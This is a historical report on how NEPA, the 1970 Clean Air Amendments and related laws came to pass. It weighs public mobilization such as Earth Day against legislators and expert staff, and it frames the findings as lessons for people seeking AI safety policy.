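# Why Congress passed the environmental laws of 1970: public mobilization, insider expertise and the lessons drawn for AI safety

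## The laws of 1970 and four explanations for them

Between December 1969 and December 1973, the United States Congress passed four laws that still underlie much of American environmental policy: the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970, the Clean Water Act of 1972 and the Endangered Species Act of 1973. President Richard Nixon signed three of them, and Congress passed the water law over his veto. Before these laws, the states had been mostly responsible for controlling pollution, with some federal money, research and advice. The new laws shifted that responsibility to the federal government and set strict limits that industry had to meet by specific dates.

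Scholars disagree about why Congress passed the environmental laws of 1970. One common account credits the public, and above all Earth Day, the nationwide demonstration of 22 April 1970. Other accounts credit a handful of legislators and their staff, professional environmental groups, or lawsuits. The disagreement is relevant to people who want governments to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence, because they have to decide how much effort to put into reaching the public and how much into working with lawmakers and officials. Environmentalists were doing both around 1970.

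### What Congress passed

Schroeder (1998), in *Rational Choice Versus Republican Moment*, treats the four laws as a single wave. He notes that each departed significantly from earlier federal law and that the air and water laws also imposed large costs on American industry.

The first of these laws was the *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (NEPA), which Nixon signed on 1 January 1970. It requires a federal agency to publish a detailed environmental impact statement before it takes any major action that significantly affects the environment. The statement must cover the expected effects, the unavoidable harms and the alternatives. Before NEPA, according to Legal Planet's *Commemorating the National Environmental Policy Act’s 50th Anniversary* (2020), federal agencies were "mission-oriented" and concentrated on how to fund, build or permit things. NEPA requires them to assess environmental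 damage as well, but it sets no limit on pollution.

The clean air law reached much further into private business. In the *Clean Air Amendments of 1970*, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which Nixon had created that year, to set national limits for widespread air pollutants that would protect public health with a margin of safety. Each state then had nine months to write a plan for meeting the health limits within three years of the plan's approval, though a governor could ask for up to two more years. Congress set the limits for cars in the statute itself. New cars of model year 1975 had to emit at least 90 percent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than the 1970 standards allowed, and a similar cut in nitrogen oxides was due a year later. These were technology-forcing standards, meaning legal limits that industry cannot yet meet when the law passes. Congress evidently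 knew that carmakers might not meet them in time, because the same act provided for a National Academy of Sciences study of whether they could and let a carmaker apply for a one-year delay if the technology was not ready.

The earlier federal law on air pollution, the *Air Quality Act of 1967*, contained no deadlines or penalties (Layzer and Rinfret 2019, *The Nation Tackles Air and Water Pollution*). By 1970 the federal government had designated less than a third of the air quality regions planned under the act, and no state had a complete set of standards for even one pollutant.

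A 1965 law had left the states to develop their own quality standards for interstate waters. The *Federal Water Pollution Control Act Amendments of 1972*, now usually called the Clean Water Act, set a national goal of ending all discharge of pollutants into navigable waters by 1985, with an interim goal of water fit for fish and recreation by July 1983. Factories and towns could no longer discharge from a pipe or other "point source" without a permit (Water Online, *Clean Water Act*, 2005). Two months after passage, Raisch, an EPA attorney, judged that the "amendments" were in effect a new act. Congress had overridden Nixon's veto by 247 to 23 in the House and 52 to 12 in the Senate (Raisch, *Federal Water Pollution Control Act Amendments*, 1972).

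The last of the four, the *Endangered Species Act of 1973*, prohibited a list of acts and imposed duties on other federal agencies. According to Kisling (2023), in *U.S. Congress Protects Endangered Species*, it covered both threatened and endangered species, including plants and animals, and gave the federal government stronger powers to intervene to protect them. Nixon had vetoed the water bill fourteen months earlier, but he congratulated Congress on this one in his *Statement on Signing the Endangered Species Act of 1973*.

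The dates matter a good deal for the argument about causes, so they are worth setting beside Earth Day.

| Date | Event | Distance from Earth Day |
|---|---|---|
| 21 November 1967 | Air Quality Act becomes law | 2 years 5 months before |
| 23 December 1969 | Congress passes NEPA | 4 months before |
| 1 January 1970 | Nixon signs NEPA | 111 days before |
| 22 April 1970 | Earth Day | |
| 31 December 1970 | Clean Air Amendments become law | 8 months after |
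| 18 October 1972 | Congress overrides the veto of the Clean Water Act | 2 years 6 months after |
| 28 December 1973 | Endangered Species Act becomes law | 3 years 8 months after |

Earth Day cannot have caused NEPA, which experts and committee staff had drafted beforehand. Earlier public concern could still have contributed. Rachel Carson's book on pesticides, *Silent Spring*, had been a bestseller in 1962, and an oil well off Santa Barbara, California, had fouled twenty miles of beaches in 1969. The clean air law passed in December 1970, eight months after Earth Day. That was long enough for the demonstration to have changed the bill, but the timing alone does not show that it did. Anyone who credits Earth Day for the laws of 1972 and 1973 also has to explain how a single day's pressure lasted for years.

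### Why the laws looked impossible

A well-known theory in economics seemed to imply that Congress would never pass laws of this kind. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that people in a large group will not act together to promote a shared interest, contrary to the common assumption, even when every member is rational, would gain from success and agrees on the goal. Each member receives the benefit whether or not she contributed, and her contribution is too small to change the result, so she does best by leaving the work to others, which economists call free riding.

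Suppose a clean air bill would be worth $10 to each of a million people and would cost each of five firms $1 million. The public would gain $10 million and the firms would lose $5 million, so on these figures the bill ought to pass. Now suppose somebody asks every citizen for $1 to campaign for the bill, while the firms consider paying $100,000 each to campaign against it. If everyone contributed, the citizens would raise $1 million, twice the firms' $500,000.

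The citizens' fund will probably stay empty, however. A contribution is worth making, in purely selfish terms, only if

*p* × *b* > *c*

where *b* is what the person stands to gain, *c* is what she pays, and *p* is how much her payment changes the odds. For a citizen, *b* is 10 dollars and *c* is 1 dollar, so her single dollar would have to raise the bill's chance of passing by more than ten percentage points. One dollar in a million cannot do that. For a firm, *b* is 1 million dollars and *c* is 100,000, which gives exactly the same threshold of ten points. But the firm's payment is a fifth of its side's whole fund, and might well shift the odds that far. The five firms can also watch one another and bargain, because each will notice if another drops out. In a dictionary entry titled *collective action* (2008), Olson expressed the contrast as a fraction: with ten identical members, each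 gets a tenth of the benefit of acting alone for the group, and with a million members, each gets a millionth.

Olson allowed for exceptions. Small groups can organize, and large ones can do so through coercion, as when a union makes membership a condition of employment. Large groups can also offer rewards only to those who pay, such as the insurance and journals that a professional association provides to its members. Olson called these selective incentives. Clean air can't serve as one, because nobody can reserve it for paying members. Environmental laws are a standard example of diffuse benefits and concentrated costs, because they help many people a little and cost a few firms a great deal.

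Schroeder quotes the legal scholar Daniel Farber, who took the theory to predict that environmental groups would not organize effectively and that environmental statutes would not pass. Richard Revesz, another legal scholar, thought the theory made it hard to explain why any federal environmental regulation existed. Yet paid membership of seven national conservation groups rose from 124,000 in 1960 to 819,000 in 1969, and the statutes passed. Peter Schuck called the rise of such groups a major predictive failure for the theorists.

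The verdict is too harsh on Olson, who claimed only that large groups have a harder time organizing, other things being equal. His theory still helps identify what needs explaining, namely what gave a million scattered beneficiaries a voice and what kept the five firms from using theirs. Layzer and Rinfret report that business was not well organized to lobby on the air and water bills, the opposite of what the theory would predict. Schroeder concedes that his account of the environmentalists' success does not explain why industry failed to block them. That failure is less puzzling for NEPA, which places its duties on federal agencies, so firms had less reason to fight it than to fight a 90 percent cut in car emissions.

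### Four channels of influence

In this report, a channel is a route by which people inside or outside government bring about a law. A channel gets credit for a law only if it had counterfactual impact, meaning that without it the law would have failed, passed later or been weaker.

Public mobilization means large numbers of citizens acting visibly, by protesting, attending teach-ins, writing letters, joining organizations or voting. People who credit it for a law have to show that this activity came before the decision and led legislators to advance or strengthen the bill or change their votes. They also have to address the possibility that politicians stirred up the public, which is a difficulty here because Senator Gaylord Nelson of Wisconsin conceived Earth Day and hired its organizer.

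Professional advocacy organizations, such as the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) and the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), are run by paid lawyers, scientists or lobbyists. In the membership figures that Schroeder cites, both groups still added next to nothing to the national total in 1972, but membership is a poor test of their influence because they work through expertise. Better evidence would be a clause in a statute that began as a group's draft, or testimony from a committee member that a group's scientists had changed his mind. There is some reason to doubt that they had such influence, because Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian, whose work Schroeder summarizes, argued that environmental groups were too new in these years to affect the laws much.

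Litigation can matter before or after a statute passes. A court ruling may push Congress to legislate, for instance by creating uncertainty that only a statute can settle. Courts may also give an existing statute its force. NEPA illustrates the difference because its text has no provision on lawsuits. If judges later turned the impact statement into a serious obstacle for agencies, litigation deserves credit for NEPA's effects but not for its passage.

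The remaining explanation credits legislators and their expert staff. Political scientists use the term policy entrepreneur for a politician, staff member or expert who puts effort into a policy for which no organized group yet demands action. Evidence for this explanation would show such people working on a bill before the public took an interest, and their draft surviving in the final text. Senator Edmund Muskie of Maine, a central figure in the clean air law, was already promoting pollution bills in 1966, when Congress adopted his proposal for a $3.55 billion fund to build sewage treatment plants. Yet the Air Quality Act that Congress passed a year later was weak, so Muskie's presence alone cannot explain why the 1970 law was so much stronger.

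These channels may also have depended on one another. If a bill needed both a competent draft and a frightened electorate, it would have failed if either had been missing, so each deserves full counterfactual credit for its passage. Dividing the credit among the four channels into percentages that add up to 100 would therefore be a mistake.

### Three questions

Much of the disagreement about the laws of 1970 comes from treating three questions as one: why Congress acted at all, why it acted when it did, and why it acted so strictly. An explanation may answer one of these questions well but do little to answer the others.

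Olson's theory bears on whether Congress would act at all, and Congress began acting well before Earth Day. It passed a water pollution law in 1948, paid for research on air pollution from 1955, and passed the first Clean Air Act in 1963 and a law on car emissions in 1965. According to Layzer and Rinfret, visible disasters helped prompt some of this action. Toxic smog killed 20 people and sickened almost 6,000 in Donora, Pennsylvania, in 1948. Stagnant air over New York in November 1962, which people at the time blamed for 80 deaths, revived interest in the 1963 legislation. Diffuse interests therefore won some legislation from Congress before the mass movement, though not much.

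The timing of the laws is hard to explain because pollution did not suddenly get worse around 1970. Some kinds were growing, but others were declining as cities banned the burning of garbage and households stopped heating with coal. Layzer and Rinfret attribute the change to a new way of seeing the problem, which raised its salience, the weight people gave it compared with other issues. Schroeder adds that people tend to want a cleaner environment as their incomes rise, and that median family income rose from $27,384 to $37,485 between 1960 and 1970, in 1996 dollars. Because income rose over a whole decade, it can help explain why the laws came in that era, but it hardly explains the particular years.

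Public concern alone doesn't explain why the laws were so strict, because Congress could have answered it with another mild law like that of 1967. Few people who marched on Earth Day can have had a view on hydrocarbon emissions in model year 1975. Somebody in Washington chose the 90 percent figure, and others accepted it. One possible explanation is the rivalry between Nixon and Muskie, who hoped to be the Democratic nominee for president. Another is that business lobbying was weak. Elliott, Ackerman and Millian proposed a less intuitive explanation, that the weakness of the environmental groups made the laws stricter because no established organization had the standing to endorse a more moderate bill.

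## NEPA, 1963–1969: a law drafted by experts and committee staff

NEPA grew out of an academic argument about how government should be organized. In 1963 Lynton Caldwell, a political scientist at Indiana University, published the article "Environment: A New Focus for Public Policy". Federal agencies then dealt with water, wildlife, public lands and pollution separately, each under its own narrow mission. Caldwell noticed that writers on ecology, public health and city planning had begun to treat the environment as a single framework within which many specific problems could be solved, and he wanted public policy to do the same. *The National Environmental Policy Act* (Dreyfus and Ingram 1985, first published in 1976) counts his argument among the building blocks of NEPA's statement of policy. Daniel Dreyfus had helped draft the law as an aide to Senator Henry Jackson of Washington, who chaired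 the Senate Committee on Interior and Insular Affairs.

### Earlier proposals, 1959–1968

The idea for NEPA's advisory council was older than Caldwell's article. In 1959 Senator James Murray introduced a bill that copied, section by section, the Employment Act of 1946, which gave the president a Council of Economic Advisers. Murray wanted a similar council for natural resources, but Congress took no action. In 1965 Russell Train, then head of the private Conservation Foundation, proposed a "Council of Ecological Advisers", according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *NEPA*, a chapter of its third annual report. Representative John Dingell of Michigan and other members introduced bills for such a council in the Congress of 1967–68, but Congress did not enact them, according to a 1969 House of Representatives report.

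In July 1968 Jackson and a House colleague held a joint colloquium on a national environmental policy. Stewart Udall, the Secretary of the Interior, told participants that policy statements would not stop destructive highways and dams, and that each agency should set up "environmental checkpoints" to assess harm in advance. Thomas Jorling, a Smithsonian lawyer, wrote a statement in the name of Dillon Ripley, the institution's secretary, calling for "detailed ecological analysis" of new technology before it was introduced. A year later Jorling was working for a Senate committee and helped to put similar words into NEPA. This detail comes from *Reconsidering NEPA* (Daniels, Follett and Salzman, 2021), a legislative history based on interviews, archives and an unpublished 1972 dissertation.

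Jackson also wanted Caldwell on his staff but had no money to hire him. He asked Train whether the Conservation Foundation would pay Caldwell as a consultant to the committee, and Train agreed, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Addressing the Quiet Crisis*. An outside organization therefore contributed to NEPA by paying for an expert inside Congress rather than by rallying members or lobbying for votes.

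### The hearing of 16 April 1969

Dingell introduced his bill on 17 February 1969 and Jackson introduced his the next day. The two bills were very similar, and neither placed any duty on an agency that wanted to build or license something. Jackson's bill, S. 1075, would have funded environmental research by the Department of the Interior, created a Council on Environmental Quality to advise the president, and required an annual report.

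The Senate held only one day of hearings on S. 1075, on 16 April. The Nixon administration opposed the bill, and its science adviser, Lee DuBridge, proposed a committee of cabinet members instead. Under questioning it emerged that this committee would have little or no full-time staff. Nixon set it up by executive order on 29 May. (The Federal Highway Administration's history has the Secretary of the Interior pointing to the new body at the April hearing, six weeks before it existed.)

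Caldwell then told the senators that a declaration of policy would achieve little unless it was "action-forcing", meaning that it compelled officials to act. He suggested that Congress consider requiring agencies to include in each proposal an evaluation of its environmental effects. According to HistoryLink, an online encyclopedia of Washington State history, Jackson agreed that without such a mechanism the bill would amount to no more than "lofty declarations". Udall and others had made similar proposals a year earlier, so Daniels and colleagues reject a popular story that the idea came to Caldwell as a young man while he watched the sun set over Hong Kong harbour. They also cite another scholar's judgment that Jackson and Caldwell had in effect scripted their exchange.

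The hearing changed Jackson's idea of where the pressure on agencies should come from. By Dreyfus and Ingram's account, he worried afterwards that the president would give little support to a council created against his wishes, so he asked his staff for an arrangement that did not depend on the White House. William Van Ness, the committee's counsel, wrote the final declaration of policy that became section 101, and Dreyfus wrote the first version of section 102. Dreyfus's version required the responsible official to make a formal "finding" on every major federal action that significantly affected the environment. The official had to find that the agency had studied the effects, that other national goals justified any unavoidable harm, and that any irreversible use of resources was warranted. Caldwell later explained in *The National Environmental Policy Act* (1976) that the drafters knew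 agencies would not willingly change their established programs.

Jennings Randolph, who chaired the Senate Public Works Committee, had told Jackson that the new provisions deserved their own hearings. Jackson's committee reported the bill on 9 July anyway, and he brought it to the floor the next morning, among the routine business that the Senate passes by consent. He had told Mike Mansfield, the majority leader, that its effects would be minor. The Senate passed it in a few minutes, with no more than seven senators present. Jackson then put a written statement into the record calling the bill perhaps the most important domestic measure of that Congress.

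### Jackson, Muskie and the "detailed statement"

Edmund Muskie, who ran the Public Works subcommittee on air and water pollution, was furious that neither he nor his committee had had a chance to amend Jackson's bill, S. 1075. He had his own bill, S. 7, on oil spills and water pollution. Some of his objections were about jurisdiction. S. 1075 sent the council's annual report to Jackson's committee alone, and Muskie feared that future environmental bills would go there too. The two men also disliked each other and were rivals for the 1972 Democratic presidential nomination.

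Muskie's more substantial objection was that a "finding" would protect the agencies. If the Interior Department wanted to lease the seabed for oil drilling, for example, Jackson's text would let an official find that the risks were justified, and a critic who went to court would have to overturn a judgment that the statute had authorized. Jackson's staff expected the findings to run to about two pages and the Bureau of the Budget, the president's budget office, to police them. They hoped that agencies would improve with experience. Muskie did not trust agencies whose main job was to build dams or license reactors to judge their own work, and he wanted the pollution-control agencies to review it.

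To force a negotiation, Muskie's committee added a policy statement to S. 7 so that it overlapped with Jackson's bill, S. 1075, and Muskie got Mansfield to hold Jackson's bill back. S. 7 was stuck as well. Mansfield eventually called in both senators and told them, "Boys, you are hurting the reputation of the Senate of the United States." Leon Billings, Muskie's aide, took a set of amendments to Van Ness, who refused them. Billings then took them to Jackson, who read them and asked whether that was all.

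Jackson presented the settlement to the Senate on 8 October. It replaced the official's "finding" with a "detailed statement". Agencies had to consult other federal agencies with environmental expertise, and both the statement and those agencies' comments would be public. In return, Muskie agreed that his proposed environmental office would supply staff to Jackson's council rather than stand on its own. Both committees would receive the annual report.

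Daniels and colleagues conclude that without Muskie the law would have been forgettable and put little pressure on the agencies. Their evidence for the change of wording is strong, and Dreyfus, who worked for the other side, describes the same change. Their claim about what would have happened without Muskie is less certain. Much of the case for him rests on the memories of Billings and Jorling, who both worked for his committee and told the story decades later. Dreyfus insists that Jackson's drafters had always expected lawsuits to keep agencies honest, and the Interior Committee's text already required agencies to develop alternatives where a proposal raised unresolved conflicts. A court might also have found some way to review a "finding", although it is much easier for a critic to show that a statement lacks detail than that an official's judgment was wrong.

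### How section 102(2)(C) works

Section 101 commits the federal government to conditions in which people and nature can exist "in productive harmony". It is hard to show that an official has broken this commitment, because it doesn't require any specific act by a particular time. Section 102(2)(C), by contrast, requires the responsible official to write an impact statement for proposals for legislation as well as for projects. The statement must describe the action's effects, its unavoidable harms, the alternatives, how short-term uses of the environment relate to its long-term productivity, and any resources the action would commit irreversibly.

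Suppose an agency wants to dam a river. Before NEPA, the only systematic evidence that reached the people deciding whether to fund the dam was often an economic analysis of its benefits in dollars. NEPA requires the agency to also describe what the dam would submerge and other ways to control floods or generate power. This statement goes forward with the proposal, so budget examiners and members of Congress see the expected harm along with the benefits.

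The agency can still build the dam, but according to Dreyfus and Ingram, the drafters expected the statement to change decisions. Agencies always have more projects than money, so a project with an "environmental horror story" attached is at a disadvantage, and a sensible administrator will put a cleaner one forward. The comments of rival agencies and the threat of a lawsuit were supposed to discourage an agency from playing down the harm. The drafters had seen rival water agencies find flaws in one another's projects and expected agencies to do the same in their comments.

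Jackson's version relied mostly on the conscience and career interests of officials inside the agency. After the compromise with Muskie, the final law also gave outsiders a public document to attack. Dreyfus came to regret some of the results, especially delay, and thought the process had become a tool for outside groups.

### The House bill and the votes

Dingell wrote his bill as an amendment to an existing law on fish and wildlife, so it went to Merchant Marine and Fisheries, a committee on which he had influence. The bill included a short policy statement, created a council and required an annual report. Members considered a version that would have let the council halt damaging projects, but the committee set it aside. Before the vote, Wayne Aspinall of Colorado, who chaired the House Interior Committee, won two concessions: a seat on the conference committee, which reconciles House and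 Senate bills, and a clause under which nothing in the act would change the responsibilities of any federal official. Dreyfus and Ingram point out that this clause would have cancelled section 102 if the conference had left the clause unchanged.

The conference softened Aspinall's clause and kept the detailed statement, with the qualification that agencies should comply "to the fullest extent possible". No member of Muskie's committee sat on the conference, but Jackson had promised to defend the settlement there. The conferees reported on 17 December.

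| Date in 1969 | Chamber | How the bill passed | What it required for each major project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 July | Senate | By consent, without debate | A "finding" by the responsible official |
| 23 September | House | 372 to 15 | Nothing |
| 20 December | Senate | No roll call | A detailed public statement |
| 23 December | House | No roll call | A detailed public statement |

The House vote of 372 to 15 is the only one that recorded how individual members voted. It shows overwhelming support for an advisory council and a declaration of principle. It doesn't measure support for the impact statement, which was not in the House bill. No member of either chamber had to go on record for or against section 102, which contained the impact statement requirement.

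Few people outside Congress followed the bill. Jackson had attracted little notice or opposition and, according to HistoryLink, did not mind keeping it that way. Daniels and colleagues report that nobody explained the Senate bill's implications to interest groups and that the news media almost entirely ignored it. *Time* magazine was an exception, warning in August 1969 that airlines, highway builders, mining companies and property developers might all be affected. When Nixon signed the law, a *New York Times* headline called Jackson the sponsor of a "Pollution Control Bill", and the paper barely mentioned impact statements.

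Those industries had good reason to fight the bill, but the histories describe no campaign by them against it or by environmental groups for it. The contest between firms and citizens in Olson's theory hardly took place over NEPA, and most of the bargaining was between two Senate committees.

### How much the public contributed

The strongest support for crediting insiders with NEPA is that nearly every important phrase in the law has a known author, and none of those authors was a protester or a lobbyist. Tarlock, in *Environmental Law* (2010), describes environmental policy in the early 1960s as a conversation among a few cabinet officials, legislators, their staffs and the older conservation groups. He sees NEPA as the culmination of their thinking and says the mass movement that followed caught them off guard. Dreyfus and Ingram go further and write that there was "no general public consciousness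 of environmental concepts" while Congress was considering the bill.

That last claim is hard to reconcile with what politicians were saying in 1969. When Jackson presented the final bill on 20 December, he described a new movement that had spread from a few conservation organizations to campuses, cities and suburbs, and he called the bill a response to the concerns of the nation's youth. As its sponsor, he had reason to exaggerate the demand for it, but other politicians acted as though the demand was real. Train, by then in the Nixon administration, helped persuade it to support NEPA rather than oppose it, partly by arguing that the bill would pass overwhelmingly whatever the White House did. The historian Brooks Flippen, whom the Federal Highway Administration quotes, thinks a veto would have risked political disaster. Dreyfus and Ingram themselves describe Nixon's signature as a late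 and lukewarm concession to "growing national concern".

The failed bills are better evidence of why NEPA passed than anyone's recollections. Experts and sympathetic legislators had been proposing an environmental council since 1959, but Congress had passed none of their bills, so expertise and a willing sponsor weren't enough. By 1969 members had introduced more than forty bills on a national environmental policy, and two senators with presidential ambitions were competing for voters who cared about the environment. Public concern plausibly explains the difference, but the comparison can't isolate its effect, because Jackson was also a more powerful sponsor than Murray had been and Murray's bill had covered a narrower subject.

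The oil well blowout off Santa Barbara in January 1969 is the best candidate for a single event that raised this concern. Train thought the spill gave the wider movement its vital impetus. When Jackson introduced S. 1075 a few weeks later, he cited it as an example of a disaster that had produced an outcry but no comprehensive program. His bill was essentially a reintroduction of one from the previous Congress, so the spill did not inspire it. Even after the spill, NEPA was not prominent enough for newspapers to follow. The spill probably helped make most members reluctant to vote against the environment, but there is no direct evidence that it won votes for NEPA.

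The spill's influence is easier to trace on Muskie's side of the Senate quarrel. It drove the drafting of his S. 7, the bill he later used as leverage against Jackson. Billings also wrote Muskie a memo that used Santa Barbara to show how a "finding" could shield an agency. Officials could have declared that other considerations outweighed the risk of drilling, and critics would have struggled to challenge them. If the memo helped persuade Muskie, the spill did more to strengthen section 102 than to get NEPA passed.

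Most members who let the bill pass did not understand what section 102 would do. Dreyfus said later that the staff had tried to interest people in the provision but had met a "gross lack of appreciation" of its significance. John Whitaker, Nixon's environmental adviser, recalled that neither he nor the president had foreseen the lawsuits. Another staff member said that Congress would have rejected the law if it "had known what it was doing". Low public attention may therefore have helped the part of NEPA that came to matter most, because a public campaign for the impact statement could have alerted the builders and developers whom *Time* had named.

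A few members did foresee its effects. Aspinall called the revised section a "new handle for environmentalists". William Harsha, a Republican on the House Public Works Committee, warned that it would reach every government agency and program. Muskie told the Senate in December that it would put strong pressure on agencies such as the Bureau of Public Roads and the Atomic Energy Commission.

It would be unfair to call the rest careless, however, because much of section 102's force came from later court decisions. The earliest impact statements were short. One on a permit for a road to Alaska's North Slope was eight typed pages, including the alternatives, and one on dredging in the Great Lakes was three.

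## Earth Day and public opinion, 1962–1970

Few voters knew about NEPA while Congress was writing it, but many were starting to worry about pollution. Popular histories often trace this concern to Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962). University at Buffalo's *Earth Day in 1970* quotes a passage in which Carson called the contamination of air, earth, rivers and sea the most alarming human assault on the environment and thought most of it irreversible. Yet three years after the book appeared, most Americans did not see pollution as a priority for the government.

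### What the polls measured

In 1965 and again in 1970, George Gallup asked a sample of the public to choose, from a list of ten national problems, the three that the government should concentrate on over the following year or two. In 1965, 17 percent chose "reducing pollution of air and water", placing it ninth, just behind highway safety. In late April 1970, 53 percent chose it, placing it second, three points behind reducing crime. These figures appear in Resources' *Environment an Enduring Concern*, a review of polling from the late 1970s.

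If respondents had picked three problems at random, 30 percent would have chosen pollution. The actual share rose from well below that level to well above it. The question measures salience well because anyone who chose pollution had to leave out another problem.

Gallup took the second poll just after Earth Day, so the two polls, five years apart, can't show how much of the 36-point rise came before Senator Gaylord Nelson announced the event in September 1969 and how much came from its publicity. Pollsters seldom repeated their questions, and Gallup had apparently not asked this one again by the late 1970s. Resources mentions numerous other polls from 1969 and 1970 that confirmed the rise, but gives no figures for them.

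At least some of the rise came before Earth Day. Conservation groups had gained hundreds of thousands of members by 1969, and that year students at the University of Michigan began selling buttons that read "Give Earth a Chance", a play on the antiwar slogan "Give Peace a Chance". The environmental historian Adam Rome recounts in *Give Earth a Chance* (2003) that *Newsweek* soon asked whether the buttons might symbolize a new age of conservation.

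The Gallup figures and a 1967 survey together suggest that most people already supported stricter pollution controls in 1967 and gave them more importance by 1970. In the 1967 survey, done for the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, 75 percent wanted carmakers to install a pollution-control device even if cars became more expensive. The result alarmed the institute, according to Climate Files' *1967 API Public Opinion Survey on Air and Water Pollution*. The comparison with Gallup is loose because the two surveys asked different questions.

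People did not yet have a single name for all these concerns. Denis Hayes, who coordinated Earth Day nationally, recalls in The Daily Climate's *How Earth Day gave birth to environmental movement* that people who fought freeways, air pollution or threats to birds thought of themselves as separate groups. He says the president of the Audubon Society, which protects birds, once asked him what clean air had to do with birds. Rome says in *Earth Day Turns 50* that nobody used the phrase "environmental movement" until the very end of 1969, and then only in stories about preparations for Earth Day. Two months after Earth Day, an editorial in the Sierra Club Bulletin (1970) described the movement as a mix of conservationists and consumer, public health, population and peace groups, and said that no one could presume to speak for all of them.

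Earth Day may therefore have done more to unite existing concerns than to create new ones. Hayes makes the bolder claim that most Americans in late 1969 would have answered a question about the environment by asking what it was, and that about 80 percent called themselves environmentalists by mid-1970. He cites no poll for either statement.

### How a teach-in became Earth Day

Nelson proposed a national teach-in on the environment in a Seattle speech seven months before Earth Day, according to EBSCO. Teach-ins were political events that students and lecturers organized on campus outside the normal curriculum. Learn (2020) writes in *Happy Birthday Earth Day* that Earth Day was in many ways "born in the muck" of the Santa Barbara oil spill. But Sever (2012) reports in *Benchmarks* that Nelson later wrote that the idea had evolved over seven years.

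Letters began to arrive at Nelson's office almost as soon as the first wire story appeared, many of them from schoolteachers, churches and community groups rather than universities. In November he set up a steering committee and asked Pete McCloskey, a Republican congressman from California, to co-chair it. Fred Dutton, an experienced Democratic operative, advised him to run the teach-in like a political campaign, with a detailed platform, standard teaching materials and vetted volunteers. Nelson took some of Dutton's advice on fundraising and running an office but refused to direct the events, telling people to mark the day "in any way they want". *A Grassroots Movement*, a page on a University of Wisconsin website about Nelson, gives this account. The university's environmental institute bears his name, so the university has some reason to flatter him, but Rome reaches much the same conclusion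 in a history for which he interviewed more than 120 participants, according to Kirkus Reviews.

Nelson needed a national office to answer the mail. Hayes, then a 25-year-old student at Harvard, flew to Washington for an interview that was scheduled for 15 minutes but lasted more than two hours, and he left with the job of organizing Earth Day in Boston. A few days later Nelson's chief of staff called to ask whether he would drop out and organize the whole country. Hayes recruited a small team, several of whom had worked in the civil rights movement or on Robert Kennedy's presidential campaign.

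The staff first planned to organize through colleges, but the organizers they sent out in January 1970 came back after a week or two and reported that student activists were not interested. The staff then went through the letters Nelson had received. Most came from college-educated women aged 25 to 35 with young children, so the office turned to community organizations and civic groups. It also took out a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* on 18 January, which gave the event its new name, Earth Day. The United Auto Workers, the main union for car workers, printed the office's newsletters and paid the postage, and the mailing list eventually reached about 60,000 names.

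The national office spent only $124,000. When its money ran low in February, Nelson considered closing it because he thought local volunteers had already made the event a success. Those volunteers planned about 12,000 or 13,000 events almost entirely on their own, as Rome explains in University at Buffalo's *Expert*. The office encouraged them to choose local problems, so people in Santa Barbara did something quite different from people in Chicago or Baltimore, as Hayes told Good Morning America.

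Schools became the most common setting for Earth Day events, although Nelson had not planned for them and Hayes's office gave them little attention. In October 1969 Rozanne Weissman, a publicist at the National Education Association, the largest teachers' organization, read about the plan for Earth Day and sent a memo to the editors of the association's state journals. An interview with Nelson and suggestions for lessons then reached hundreds of thousands of teachers. Weissman probably did as much to enlarge Earth Day as anyone in Washington, at almost no cost.

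### Where the figure of 20 million comes from

Nearly every account says 20 million people took part, a number that began as a press estimate. Irish America attributes it to the wire services, which added up reports from around the country. Hayes remembers that journalists in New York could see an enormous crowd from their windows while reports came in from everywhere else, and he calls the resulting estimate "revealed wisdom".

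Estimates of New York's Earth Day crowd differ. Pruitt, writing for the History Channel, estimates that 250,000 people gathered on Fifth Avenue, while Learn says that more than 100,000 marched in the city.

Schoolchildren may account for half of the national total of 20 million. The National Education Association estimated that 10 million of them took part in some activity, and about 10,000 schools scheduled programs. That averages 1,000 pupils per school, which is plausible only if entire schools joined in. If these figures are right, many of the participants were children whose teachers had organized something for them, and far fewer were adults who had decided to demonstrate.

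A 1973 survey provides a rough check on the estimate that 20 million people, about a tenth of all Americans, took part in Earth Day. Interviewers asked roughly 1,300 young adults whether they had ever taken part in a "demonstration, protest, march, or sit-in", and only 48 of them, fewer than 4 percent, mentioned one from 1970. The economists Hungerman and Moorthy (2023), who used the survey in *Every Day Is Earth Day*, a study of the event's long-term effects, point out that people may not have thought of a clean-up or a teach-in as a demonstration, and that others may have named protests from other years instead. The survey doesn't refute the estimate, but it does suggest that most participants did not consider what they were doing a protest.

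The true turnout may matter less in explaining why Congress acted than what politicians believed it was. A legislator who read in the newspaper that 20 million people had taken part had no better figure to go by.

### A protest that a senator started

Earth Day is hard to classify as either insider work or public mobilization, because its founder, Nelson, was a sitting senator. He said he wanted to "force the issue" into the country's political debate. In The Allegheny Front's *How a Rag-Tag Crew of Hippies, Housewives and Politicians Created Earth Day*, Rome credits Earth Day's success to combining the power of the Washington establishment with the energy of local organizers.

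Nelson had only a speech and a small office, so he needed local groups to hold the events. Groups like the one at Michigan would probably have held events without him, but they would have struggled to agree on a common date or attract national news coverage. Some of the credit that people give to public mobilization in 1970 therefore belongs to a legislator. Rome concludes that politicians should do more to engage citizens and that environmental organizations should do more to encourage grassroots activism.

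The crowds seem to have impressed the White House. Hayes says that John Ehrlichman, a former aide to Nixon, told him over dinner that the president had watched the rallies in Washington and New York and decided that day to create the Environmental Protection Agency. The story is Hayes's recollection of Ehrlichman's recollection, and both men had reasons to like it. Even in Ehrlichman's account, the plan for the agency came from a commission on government organization that Nixon had already appointed. If so, Earth Day helped get an existing insider proposal adopted.

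### The "Dirty Dozen"

Within two weeks of Earth Day, Nixon sent troops into Cambodia and National Guardsmen shot dead four students at Kent State University in Ohio. Hayes recalls that the environment disappeared from view. He and his colleagues, now called Environmental Action, turned to that autumn's congressional elections. They named a "Dirty Dozen" of House members with poor environmental records and set out to defeat them. McCloskey told KQED that everyone laughed at "a bunch of kids".

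Seven of the twelve lost, two Democrats and five Republicans. The first to lose was George Fallon of Baltimore, who chaired the House Public Works Committee and opposed mass transit. Paul Sarbanes, a young challenger, beat him in the primary. In Legal Planet's *The Dirty Dozen Rides Again* (2019), Hayes says politicians concluded that if Fallon was vulnerable, everyone was.

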